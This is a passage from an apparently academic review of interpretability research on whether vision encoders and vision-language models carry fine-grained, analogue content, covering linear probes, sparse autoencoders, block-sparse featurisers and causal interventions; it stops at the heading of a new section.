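The line-tilt task in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) comes closest to testing a single fine-grained feature. A linear probe read the angle of a line segment from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a mean error of 2.2 degrees. The error rose only to 2.4 degrees after the connecting network, which passes the image to the language model. When asked which dot the line pointed to, the model was off by 4.2 dots on one question and 5.6 on another, while estimates based on the encoder were off by only 0.7. The exact figures are uncertain because the set had just 68 images, but the gap between the model's answers and the encoder-based estimates is large.

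The evidence for slant is weaker than it first appears. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues trained a ridge probe on the vectors that enter the language model. For three models, it explained 83 to 89 percent of the variation in physical slant and gave more than 330 different estimates for 400 images, which they describe as essentially continuous. However, a linear probe gives slightly different estimates for almost any two images, even if it recovers very little about slant. The mean errors were 10 to 14.5 degrees, which fits those percentages only if the researchers gave convex and concave folds opposite signs. In that case, a probe that recovered only the direction of the fold, and always gave the average slant for that direction, would explain about 93 percent of the variation with a mean error of about 10 degrees.

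Two other results from the same study are better evidence of fine grain. Probes recovered optical slant, which corresponds directly to the texture gradient, with an R² of 0.988 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Given the range of slants in the set, this means a typical error of about 1.2 degrees, although the set had only ten values of optical slant. After the researchers fine-tuned the layers that combine vision and language, the mean error of the model's own answers fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, much lower than the probe's 14.5 degrees for the same model. This suggests that the encoder's output contained more detail about slant than the linear probe extracted. The answers still formed narrow bands around certain values.

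*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial detail instead of a single magnitude. The model is given a square grid of coloured cells and a key, such as white 0, red 1, blue 2, and has to write out the grid as numbers. The image is always 512 by 512 pixels, so more cells mean smaller cells. With three colours, GPT-5.2 copied 94 percent of 12 × 12 grids without error, but no 20 × 20 grid. Gemini 3 Pro copied 47 percent of the 20 × 20 grids without error. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, was already close to chance at 12 × 12, with 35 percent of cells correct.

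The researchers then trained a small probe with one hidden layer to name the colour of each cell from the activations of a frozen encoder. For both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the probe named every cell correctly in 32 × 32 grids. In 48 × 48 grids, its accuracy was 99 percent for InternVL and 72 percent for Qwen. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the gap between what the encoder carries and what the model expresses "digital agnosia", after visual agnosia, the neurological condition in which people see clearly but can't recognise what they see.

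The probe had advantages over the model. It trained on 8,000 grids, which at 32 × 32 means about 8 million labelled cells, while the model had no training specific to the task. The probe also received the position of each cell, whereas the model had to track position through a long list of numbers. In the open models, accuracy fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, which is consistent with losing track of position. The probe also read the encoder before the step that merges neighbouring patches, so some detail may never have reached the language model.

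With ten colours instead of three, the probe's accuracy on 48 × 48 grids fell from 99 to 91 percent for InternVL, while the accuracy of Qwen's written answers for 6 × 6 grids rose from 70 to 82 percent. More colours make each cell harder to identify but may make it easier for the model to keep track of its place in the grid. Because every cell has one of a few distinct colours, Grid2Matrix tests how small a patch of colour the system can locate and report, not how finely it distinguishes shades. Testing that would require closer colours, such as two reds as similar as the paint chips.

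*Sophon* (2026) addresses the objection that the probe was trained on the task and the model was not. On its spatial tasks, linear probes on CLIP features reached 85 to 97 percent accuracy, while LLaVA-NeXT, which uses such features, answered 41 to 48 percent of questions correctly. Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on 10,000 examples raised its answer accuracy by 34.5 points but changed the accuracy of probes on its encoder far less. The model had lacked the ability to turn the encoder's information into answers, and fine-tuning supplied most of that ability.

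The loss doesn't always occur at the same stage. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) recovered the positions of points in charts with 100 percent accuracy from three encoders, but less accurately from the language models' layers. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that some encoders carry little information about how objects are arranged. A full model can also answer more accurately than its encoder's spatial detail would allow. In one test in *Sophon*, a full model beat the probe on its encoder because it could use general knowledge about cars and cats to answer questions such as whether a car is beneath a cat.

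The rotation study has the fairest comparison, because the probe and the model's output stage both compute weighted sums of the same vector, the last layer's activations. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe on that vector and scored both the probe and the model's answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For sorting rotations into small, medium and large, the probe beat the model's answers by 17 to 19 points. For exact angles, the difference was at most 1.4 points, and the probe scored only 13 to 16. So these models had unused information about coarse rotation but, as far as a linear probe can detect, hardly any about fine rotation. A gap between encoder and answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder represents fine detail.

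### How much precision a task needs

Another way to study grain is to remove precision from an encoder's activations and see which tasks suffer. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this with DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. They wanted to decide how accurately their block-sparse featuriser, a new tool for decomposing activations, needed to reconstruct those activations. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed linear probes for three tasks. They measured fidelity as the R² between the original and rounded activations, so a fidelity of 0.8 means the rounding error equalled 20 percent of the original variation.

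Reducing fidelity to about 0.8 had essentially no effect on classifying images or dividing them into labelled regions, but estimating depth needed a fidelity of about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. This makes sense because a small error in an activation can change a predicted category only near a boundary between categories, but it shifts every estimate of a continuous distance.

Both levels allow coarse rounding. If an activation follows a normal distribution, three well-chosen values are enough for a fidelity of 0.81, and five for 0.92. The content can still be finer than the individual activations. An embedding of 768 activations with three possible values each has an enormous number of possible states, and a probe that adds up many activations can average out much of the rounding error. Similarly, many people who each report a temperature as cold, mild or hot can together track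 it quite closely.

The test shows that a depth probe relies on finer differences between activations than a classification probe does. It doesn't show how fine the depth estimates are, or whether either task needs small differences in hue or tilt. Overall fidelity can also miss such differences. The difference between two similar reds might account for less than a hundredth of one percent of the variation in the activations, so rounding could erase it while fidelity stayed above 0.99. Because the researchers added the probes, the results show what information can be read from DINOv3's activations, but not whether DINOv3 uses it.

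### Decodable and used information

The main objection to all this evidence is that a probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the language model's middle layers, across three models and twelve benchmarks. But swapping those layers' states between inputs had little effect on the answer, which changed only when they swapped the final layers' states. Many answers also stayed the same even when they blurred the image completely. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found in *Where To Look?* that the patches with the greatest causal effect on an answer often lay outside the part of the image that the question was about. A probe trained on patches from that part could succeed even if the model relied on others.

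Defenders of probing can reply that a linear probe does little more than a network's own layers do, since each layer also starts from weighted sums. If a linear probe can easily read the tilt of a line, so can the next layer. The reply shows that the network could use the information with little computation, which the gains from fine-tuning confirm, but not that the network was already using it.

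In a method called RotationCue, Wang and colleagues trained a small decoder on other images to read the coarse size of a rotation from the encoder, then gave the result to the same model as text. Accuracy rose by 22 to 28 points on the coarse task and by 6 to 12 points on exact angles. Cues taken from the wrong example didn't help, so the content of the text mattered. However, the model received this information through a decoder that the researchers had built. The experiment shows that the encoder's information was good enough to improve the answers, and that the model had not been making full use of it.

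On the use-based account of content, this is a reason to deny that the model represented the size of the rotation before the researchers intervened, at least for the purpose of answering their question. The encoder may still have used the same activations for something else, such as recognising a chair from an unusual angle. A probe cannot show whether it did, because a probe is a new component added to the model and doesn't test how the existing components use the activations. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

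### Seeing and naming

A multimodal model's encoder can register detail that its answer leaves out, much as the shopper calls both paint chips "red" despite seeing that one is more orange. A test that counted only words would underestimate how much detail either of them registers. People also misjudge where the line points in the line-tilt task, as the models do.

But the human gap is between two things that people do. The shopper can point to the more orange chip, match it to a sample or turn a dial until two colours agree, and we say that the shopper sees the difference because of this behaviour. The fine detail in an encoder often shows up only in a probe that someone else has trained. The comparison with agnosia also fails here, because neurologists test the patient's own eyesight to establish that it is intact, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a separate reader attached to the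 encoder. The closest equivalent to the shopper's pointing would be a forced choice by the model itself, or a gradual change in the probability it gives to the word "yes" as two colours move apart.

The shopper and the language model also give coarse answers for different reasons. The shopper runs out of words, but a model that answers "90 degrees" for a rotation of 60 could have answered "60". When people estimate angles in numbers, their wrong answers stay close to the true value, which suggests that their verbal answers still draw on a graded representation. If a model's answers cluster on a few round numbers even without an image, a lack of words cannot explain the clustering.

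## Continuous features and discrete features inside vision models

A probe can find only a property that a researcher trains it to read. Feature decomposition uses only the activations and looks for a limited set of parts that add up to them. Those parts might be continuous, such as a single feature that varies through every hue, or discrete, such as separate features for particular hues. Which kind researchers find depends partly on their method. The clearest example is the orientation of curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, which researchers have described in three different ways.

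### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, has a small family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves. Each neuron responds most to curves that face one direction, and its response fades as the curve rotates away from that direction. Unlike a straight line, a curve looks different after half a turn, so its orientation covers the full 360 degrees.

Researchers display these responses with a radial tuning curve. They draw artificial curves at every orientation and plot a neuron's activation for each as the distance from a central point, in the direction of the curve's orientation. A neuron with one preferred orientation produces a single petal, while one that responded equally to every orientation would produce a circle. The curve neurons' petals point in many directions, with gaps at orientations where no neuron responds strongly.

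Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the part of the layer that contains most of the curve neurons. Some of its features closely matched known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps in the orientations those neurons cover. The network had been responding to the missing orientations through combinations of neurons. The SAE also split a neuron that responded to curves at two very different orientations into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained further SAEs that penalised activity more heavily, the feature for both orientations became weaker and the two single-orientation features became stronger. Gorton presents these results as early examples, not as a systematic survey.

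Fel and colleagues applied their block-sparse featuriser to the same network. Its basic unit is a block of directions that are active together, instead of a single direction. One block of 16 directions was active for curves at every orientation, and its contribution to the activations traced a closed loop as a curve rotated. On this description, the neurons and the SAE features each capture part of one continuous structure.

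Rotating a curve through a full turn returns the image to where it started, so any continuous function of the image, including the raw pixels, traces a closed loop. The method also gathered the responses to all orientations into one small block without orientation labels, and this needs explaining more than the loop does.

### The shape of the loop

Fel and colleagues split the block's contribution m(θ) at orientation θ into Fourier modes:

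m(θ) = m₀ + Σ [a(ω) cos(ωθ) + b(ω) sin(ωθ)],

where ω is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a(ω) and b(ω) are vectors. Mode 1 completes one cycle per turn and takes a different value at every orientation. Mode 2 completes two cycles, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve after half a turn. Mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees. The first three modes hold 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance.

Enough Fourier modes can describe any loop, so the researchers checked whether noise could have produced the higher modes. They kept only mode 1 of the input to the block, replaced the rest with random noise of equal size, and passed the result through the block. The table gives their results as percentages of the variance, with one calculated row added.

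| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Mode 1 plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bell-shaped petals (calculated) | 43 | 30 | 16 | 7 |

Noise clearly does not explain the higher modes. But the last row suggests a simpler explanation than the one Fel and colleagues give. They treat the modes as symmetries that the network has learned, and use mode 2 to explain why some families of neurons respond twice per turn. Suppose instead that every unit has an ordinary bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ. The share of mode ω is then proportional to

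exp(−σ²ω²),

whichever orientations the units prefer. With σ at 20 degrees, this gives nearly the same shares as the raw response. The higher modes may therefore be nothing more than the Fourier description of a set of petals.

The higher modes still affect how finely the block represents orientation. Mode 2 changes twice as much per degree of rotation as mode 1, and mode 3 three times as much. Given the measured shares of variance, the block's contribution moves about twice as fast as it would on a simple circle with the same total variance. If noise were equal in all directions, the threshold for telling two similar curves apart would be about half as large.

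The higher modes also change how the distance between two points on the loop grows with the difference in orientation. The typical distance is about four times as large for curves 60 degrees apart as for curves 10 degrees apart, but it grows by only about another quarter between 60 and 180 degrees. Distances in the block therefore track differences in orientation well among similar curves but only weakly among very different ones.

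### Why an SAE divides a circle

An SAE approximates a vector of activations x by a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider SAEs that minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

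The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity. Other SAEs drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

Suppose the network represents some property as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four features, one for each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. A point on an axis needs one feature with an activation of 1. A point halfway between two axes needs two features at 0.71 each, for a total activation of 1.41, although its vector has the same length. An extra feature pointing straight at it would reduce the total to 1. The table shows the effect of adding more features, assuming that the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly.

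| Features around the circle | Arc on which each is active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 degrees | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90 degrees | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30 degrees | 1.01 |

Dividing the circle more finely always lowers the penalty, though by less and less. Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The circle was the same in each case, so the number of pieces comes from the penalty and the number of available features, not from the data.

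This makes the size of an SAE's dictionary a poor guide to how many things a network represents. Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE may use most of its features to divide up a few common continuous properties and so miss rarer ones. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features captured only about 3 million distinct properties.

They also found reason to doubt that this happens on a large scale. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape and used about two features per dimension. A likely reason is that a feature becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold. On a circle of fixed size, a high threshold picks out a narrow arc. If lengths vary, a vector of length 2 pointing 60 degrees away from the feature's direction gives the same sum as a vector of length 1 pointing straight along it,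 so no threshold can isolate an arc. Activations in real networks probably do vary in length, for instance with the contrast of a curve. Yet Gorton's features divide orientation into petals in a real network. Michaud and colleagues' own SAE for that layer had many pairs of features with nearly identical directions, which could come from fine division or from duplication.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several outcomes. They call a continuous low-dimensional shape in activation space a manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs all of it. If different features cover different regions, the SAE tiles the manifold. Tiling takes two forms:

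- In shattering, the regions hardly overlap, so different points activate separate sets of features.
- In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

In tests on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at a time. It shattered them when it could use fewer and diluted them when it could use more. Bhalla and colleagues then found that SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B diluted manifolds for properties such as temperature and the days of the week. They did not run this test on a vision model. The evidence for tiling in vision models comes mainly from curve detectors.

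A tiled representation of orientation can still be continuous. When the features' response ranges overlap, a curve between two preferred orientations partly activates both features. Neighbouring features also point in similar directions. With 24 features around a circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.97. The whole pattern of activity therefore varies continuously with orientation. It resembles a set of narrow, unordered bins only if we list which features are active and ignore their strengths and directions.

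### Blocks instead of directions

The block-sparse featuriser starts from a different picture of activations, which Bhalla and colleagues call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, with each mᵢ a point on manifold Mᵢ,

where the sum covers only the few manifolds that are relevant to the input. An image patch with a curved red edge in shadow might be the sum of a point on a manifold for orientation, one on a manifold for hue and one on a manifold for lighting. If each manifold is a straight line from the origin, this reduces to the picture behind an SAE.

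Fel and colleagues' featuriser gives each block its own directions and computes a short vector of coordinates for it. In their main version, the directions in a block are perpendicular, and the coordinates are the activation vector's projections onto them, multiplied by a common scale factor. The featuriser keeps the few blocks with the longest coordinate vectors, sets the rest to zero and adds up the blocks it kept. Coordinates can be negative, so a block can contain a whole circle.

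The length of an active block's coordinate vector shows how strongly the property is present, and the vector's direction shows which value the property has. In a two-dimensional block for hue, the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) would represent the same hue at different strengths, while (0.8, 0.6) would represent a different hue at the same strength as (0.6, 0.8).

Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations with a known structure. They used 128 shapes, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, and added four together to make each activation. For each shape, they measured how much of its contribution the best-matching block explained. The three versions of the featuriser scored an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with full knowledge of the shapes. An ordinary SAE scored 0.53, even though they let it combine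 as many features as each shape needed.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) got a weaker result in a separate study, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. The version they tested on similar data scored 0.77, against 0.36 for single SAE features. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. Fel and colleagues reported results from the best settings they found in a search, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

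Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained the featuriser ten times with different random starting points. Some curved shapes fitted into one block in some runs but were split between two in others. Every shape fitted into a single block in at least one run, so the splitting comes from training rather than from the shapes. When they prevented overlapping blocks from being active together, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77 to 90 percent.

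Splitting seems more common in real networks. In the vision encoders DINOv3 and CLIP, the same researchers found blocks that responded to the colour, position and orientation of artificial images, but most features were spread over several blocks. The single block for curves in InceptionV1 may therefore be unusual.

### How many dimensions a concept fills

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave the blocks for DINOv3 up to 16 dimensions each and measured how many they used. Their measure, the stable rank, is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. It equals 1 if the coordinates lie on a line, 2 if they spread evenly around a circle and 16 if they fill all the dimensions equally. The average over 32,000 blocks stayed between two and four, even when far more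 dimensions were available. They suggest that images of a three-dimensional world might tend to produce such values.

A concept can have a stable rank of about three without varying in three independent ways. Orientation varies in only one way, but the curve block in InceptionV1 needs two dimensions for each Fourier mode. If mode 1 has equal variance in its two dimensions, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, or 2.3 if one squares the variances before comparing them. DINOv3's average stable rank is therefore compatible with many of its concepts each varying along a single curved line.

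Not every block represents a property with a natural scale. One DINOv3 block covers a rabbit's face, with the nose and eyes in different regions, and another runs from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. Both blocks allow smooth movement between points, but there is no established unit for the distance between the eye and nose regions. Properties such as hue, tilt or brightness are better for testing questions about analogue content.

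### A block that follows the light

Fel and colleagues looked for such a property in DINOv3 by rendering twelve 3D models. They moved a simulated sun around each model at several heights and ranked the blocks by how well their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve. One block followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another the amount of cast shadow. At every height, the length of the first block's coordinate vector rose and fell with the true luminance as the sun circled.

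This is good evidence of an analogue vehicle for a magnitude in a recent encoder. It also shows more than a probe would, since nobody had trained the block to measure light. However, the researchers picked the block from thousands using the same images they then used to show its behaviour. A chance match is unlikely, because the same pattern appears on twelve different shapes, but a test on new objects would rule it out.

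The luminance graph doesn't require a multi-dimensional block either. It plots one number, the length of the coordinate vector, and a single SAE feature could in principle rise and fall in the same way. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to divide lighting into many features, one for each region and intensity, but they support this with the general argument about tiling rather than with results from an SAE on the same images.

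It is also unclear whether the block represents illumination or brightness. More sunlight makes an object's pixels brighter, so the average pixel value would also rise with illumination. A researcher could test this by comparing a dark object in strong light with a pale object in weak light, chosen so that both send the same amount of light to the camera. A block that represents illumination should respond differently to the two objects.

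### The objection that the method builds in its answer

SAEs are designed to find single directions and block-sparse featurisers to find groups of directions, and each method finds what it is designed to find. A sceptic may conclude that the results reflect the researchers' assumptions more than the network. Fel and colleagues accept that each method builds in assumptions, since they describe every featuriser as a hypothesis about how activations arise. They therefore need a way to compare these hypotheses without favouring one in advance.

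Reconstruction error cannot do this, because it falls whenever blocks get larger. They therefore compare description lengths, the number of bits it takes to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy, which they set with their rounding test on DINOv3. The total is

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N.

The first term is the number of bits needed to state which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. The next two are the bits for the coordinates and the remaining error, and the last is the bits for the dictionary, divided over N vectors. Grouping reduces the first term most. Naming 16 out of 4,096 blocks of four directions takes about 148 bits, whereas naming 64 out of 16,384 separate directions takes about 600. But larger blocks need more coordinates, so grouping directions that don't belong together wastes bits.

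For the main version of the featuriser, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those from single directions in every setting. The result was less clear for the version with the fewest constraints, where the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions sometimes did just as well. The researchers say the differences near the best size are small.

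Even a clearly better result for blocks would show only that they summarise the activations efficiently. JPEG files store photographs efficiently as sums of wave patterns, but that doesn't mean the camera or the scene works with wave patterns. A compact description is evidence about the network only if later layers use the blocks as units.

On artificial data, the featuriser finds curved shapes when they exist, which partly answers the objection. But the evidence suggests that it also finds multi-dimensional shapes when there are none. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three unrelated line segments end up in a single three-dimensional block. When they gave the featuriser blocks of different sizes, training still did not match the segments to the smallest blocks. A DINOv3 block that fills three dimensions could likewise contain three separate one-dimensional features. The shape of the points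 would help to tell these cases apart, because two unrelated features that rarely occur together form a cross, while a circular property forms a ring.

The noise test on the curve block shows only that the higher Fourier modes come from the network's response. It does not compare a trained network with an untrained one, and a network with random weights might produce part of the same structure, as with number-selective units.

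The evidence for a continuous structure is much stronger for curve orientation than for DINOv3's blocks in general. Researchers varied orientation directly, and the responses of the neurons, the SAE features and the block all change gradually as the curve turns.

### Features that people can interpret

Researchers often judge a decomposition by whether people can understand its features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood SAE features from six vision transformers: two supervised classifiers, DINOv2, DINOv3, and the language-trained models CLIP and SigLIP. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the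 feature in words.

The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the larger supervised classifier scored 86 on the clicking task, CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. Descriptions of the supervised classifier's features also fitted the images better and agreed more with one another. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although its scores were among the lowest.

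Colin and colleagues then found that models had higher clicking scores if their features were active in small, well-defined regions and if their embeddings matched people's judgments of coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of such judgments, the rank correlation with the clicking scores was 0.84. For fine similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, the correlations were −0.41 on one dataset and 0.20 on another, and neither was statistically significant.

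With only six models, a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated. A second dataset for coarse similarity gave a correlation of 0.71, which was not significant either. The same problem affects the claim that interpretability is unrelated to performance. The correlation between how well descriptions fitted a model's features and how well the model divided images into labelled regions was −0.77, which does not suggest that the two are independent. The models also differed little in how well they matched fine similarity judgments, which makes any correlation with that measure harder to detect.

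Still, the study gives a reason not to use interpretability to measure fineness of grain. Features do better on both tasks if people can point to or name them, and people have few names for fine differences. A feature for curves at 40 degrees and its neighbour at 55 would probably get the same description. The SAE could also have made some features hard to interpret by cutting continuous properties into pieces. Even the "fine" judgments in this study concern differences far above the human discrimination threshold.

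### Position on a manifold as content

A manifold like the one for curve orientation is analogue in the mirroring sense, at least for nearby values, because similar curves have similar positions on it. It satisfies the continuity conception only as an idealisation, because the network runs on a digital computer, and it is not analogue at all on the conception that depends on copying. Bhalla and colleagues admit that calling these structures manifolds is partly convention and partly hope.

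A position on the curve manifold represents in analogue form, in Dretske's sense, the information that there is a curve, because it also specifies which way the curve faces.

Position on a manifold is also a promising criterion for when two contents are the same. If the decomposition separates hue from location, moving a paint chip would change the distance between whole embeddings but not the position on a hue manifold. Two images would then have the same hue content if they shared a position on that manifold, whatever else differed.

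Positions on a manifold also depend less on the decomposition method than individual features do. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for the same language model, the features matched poorly, but the coordinates the SAEs gave points on a known manifold agreed closely. Two decompositions can divide a circle into different features and still place each point at the same position. Researchers have not yet shown this for hue or tilt in a vision encoder.

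However, position does not determine how finely to divide contents. As with whole embeddings, a researcher still has to choose an amount of noise, a success rate or a reader.

Position alone also does not determine what a point represents. The featuriser's coordinates are determined only up to a rotation, since rotating all the directions in a block together describes the same activations equally well. As with quality spaces, we also need to know which stimuli lead to each position.

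Finally, later layers may not use position at all. Some neurons in the visual cortex, called complex cells, in effect combine several inputs into one measure of strength, so they respond to an edge of a certain orientation wherever it lies within a small region. A later layer in a network could do the same with the curve block by responding only to the length of its coordinate vector. It would then treat curves at 30 and 40 degrees identically, so on the use-based account their different positions would not differ in content for that layer.

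## Changing graded features and watching the output

To find out whether later layers use a position on a manifold, a researcher has to change the position and run those layers again. Suppose a network's activations place a paint chip at 20 degrees of hue. The researcher shifts the activations in small steps to where they would be for 22, 24 and 26 degrees, keeps everything else fixed and records the output each time. If later layers use a graded value, the output should change slightly at every step and in order. If those layers sort hues into discrete states, the output should stay constant and then change abruptly. If they don't use hue, the output shouldn't change.

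A jump in the output does not show that the internal value was discrete, because the network may sort values into categories at any point after the layer where the feature was changed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of the activations that varies continuously, although later layers respond only to whether it is positive or negative. Such a part could be an analogue vehicle for hue even if the network used it only to divide hues into two classes.

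### Position in a 3D model

In the largest experiment of this kind, the output changed in jumps. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a three-dimensional object into a code and rebuilds the object from it. The code consists of 4,096 vectors of 64 numbers, and each vector belongs to one point sampled from the object. The researchers encoded 53,000 objects and trained an SAE with 512 features on the vectors. About eight features were active for each vector.

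Position varies continuously, so one might expect three features that rise along the three axes. Instead, most features were active in one region or in several stripes along an axis, and inactive elsewhere. To test whether the decoder uses these features, Miao and colleagues removed them gradually. They replaced each vector z with

z′ = z − t f d,

where f is the feature's activation, d its direction, and t the share removed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They did this for 16 features per object, 848,000 removals in all, and measured the squared error of the rebuilt object at each step.

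The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, hardly changing at first, then rising quickly over a short interval and levelling off. The more a removal damaged the object overall, the more its curve resembled a single step. For the most damaging removals, the error reached half its final value when about half the feature was gone. For the least damaging ones, it reached that point earlier for some features and later for others.

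The rebuilt objects also changed abruptly. When the researchers weakened a feature for one end of an axis, parts of the objects vanished at that end and appeared nearer the middle without passing through the positions in between. In another test, they replaced one region's feature with another region's at equal strength, and a cobblestone path moved to the new region and kept its shape.

The S-shaped curves are weaker evidence of discrete states than these images, because smooth movement can produce them too. Suppose that a soft-edged blob, whose density follows a bell curve with standard deviation w, slides steadily along an axis until it is 3w from where it started. After it has moved a distance δ, its squared error relative to the original is proportional to

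1 − exp(−δ² / 4w²).

The first tenth of the slide produces 2 percent of the final error, the middle tenth 14 percent and the last tenth 6 percent. The error reaches half its final value almost exactly halfway through the slide. A longer slide would make the curve steeper but move its halfway point towards the start, so a longer slide doesn't explain all the data. Still, squared error is a poor measure for distinguishing a slide from a jump, and tracking where each part of the object goes would be better.

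### The model or the tool

Miao and colleagues conclude that Dora-VAE represents position in discrete states. The main alternative is that the model represents position continuously and the SAE split that representation into separate features, as SAEs do with curve orientation. Fel and colleagues call the many separate curve features an artefact of the method rather than a property of the network.

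Several details of the experiment favour this alternative. Dora-VAE first applies a positional encoding to its input coordinates, which usually means replacing each coordinate with sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. An SAE feature that is active only where such a wave is high would form stripes along the axis, even though the wave is continuous. The features also varied between SAEs. When Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data and matched their features, the average cosine similarity was 0.42 with 256 features, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect that similarity falls because a larger dictionary has more ways to cover the same space. If the network had fixed regions of its own, the features of different SAEs should match more closely.

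Miao and colleagues argue that discreteness comes from training. The training signal that shapes a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's activation, so the direction gradually specialises in the positions where the feature is strongest. But this argument would also apply to colour, yet image autoencoders turn gradual changes in their codes into gradual changes in colour. The researchers also checked whether an SAE bias could explain why the halfway points shift. The total effect of removing a feature on the error predicted the shift better than the feature's average strength or how often it was active. This is evidence against one kind of bias, but it does not help determine whether the SAE divided a continuous position into regions.

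Even if each feature is only on or off, together they can represent position finely. Eight striped features, each with stripes half as wide as the last, can distinguish 256 positions along an axis. The cobblestone path kept its shape when it moved, so something other than the swapped feature must have encoded the arrangement of its stones.

Whether such a code is analogue depends on how the features overlap. With halving stripes, two neighbouring positions can differ in all eight features, as neighbouring numbers can in binary. Suppose instead that each feature covers a 10-centimetre region, and each region starts 1 centimetre after the previous one. Moving a point by 1 centimetre switches one feature off and another on, and moving it by 3 centimetres switches three off and three on. This code is analogue in the mirroring sense, like the clock that moves in steps. Counting how many features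 change as a point moves would show which kind of code Dora-VAE has, without any intervention.

### Jumps caused by the path

Gradually removing a feature moves the activations along a straight line, which may take them off the curve on which their natural values lie. This alone can make a graded code seem to jump. In the earlier two-unit code for hue, cos h and sin h, later layers might read the hue from the angle of the vector. A researcher could then move the vector from a hue of 0 degrees to one of 170 degrees, either around the circle or straight across it.

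| Share of the path completed | Hue read, around the circle | Hue read, straight across |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43° | 5° |
| 40% | 68° | 19° |
| 50% | 85° | 85° |
| 60% | 102° | 151° |
| 75% | 128° | 165° |

On the straight path, the hue changes by 19 degrees over the first 40 percent of the distance and by 132 degrees over the next 20 percent, even though the code and the reader are both continuous. Between hues of 20 and 22 degrees, the two paths are practically the same, so small steps largely avoid the problem.

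Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged its activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activations between days in 50 steps. The model's probabilities shifted through the days in order when the activations followed the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days when they followed a straight line. On the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

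Distances along the curve also correlated with differences in the model's normal outputs, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances. However, there is nothing between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the fitted curve passes through states that may never occur. Hue does have intermediate values, and a researcher can record the activations for each of them. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a link between a video model's behaviour and its internal geometry for the position of a simulated car.

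These results further weaken the case for discrete states in Dora-VAE. Removing half of a position feature may produce a vector that does not correspond to any position, and the decoder's response to such a vector could explain why parts of an object suddenly reappear.

### Steering an image generator

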